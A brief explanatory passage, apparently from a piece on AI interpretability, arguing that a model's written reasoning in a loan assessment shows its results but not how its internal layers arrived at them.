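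Even reasoning that passes both tests records only the results the model wrote down. The text doesn't show how the model got 45 per cent from the applicant's file, or why it compared her debts with her income instead of looking at her savings. The layers that produced each token determined both, and finding out how takes the same internal analysis as for any other deep network.
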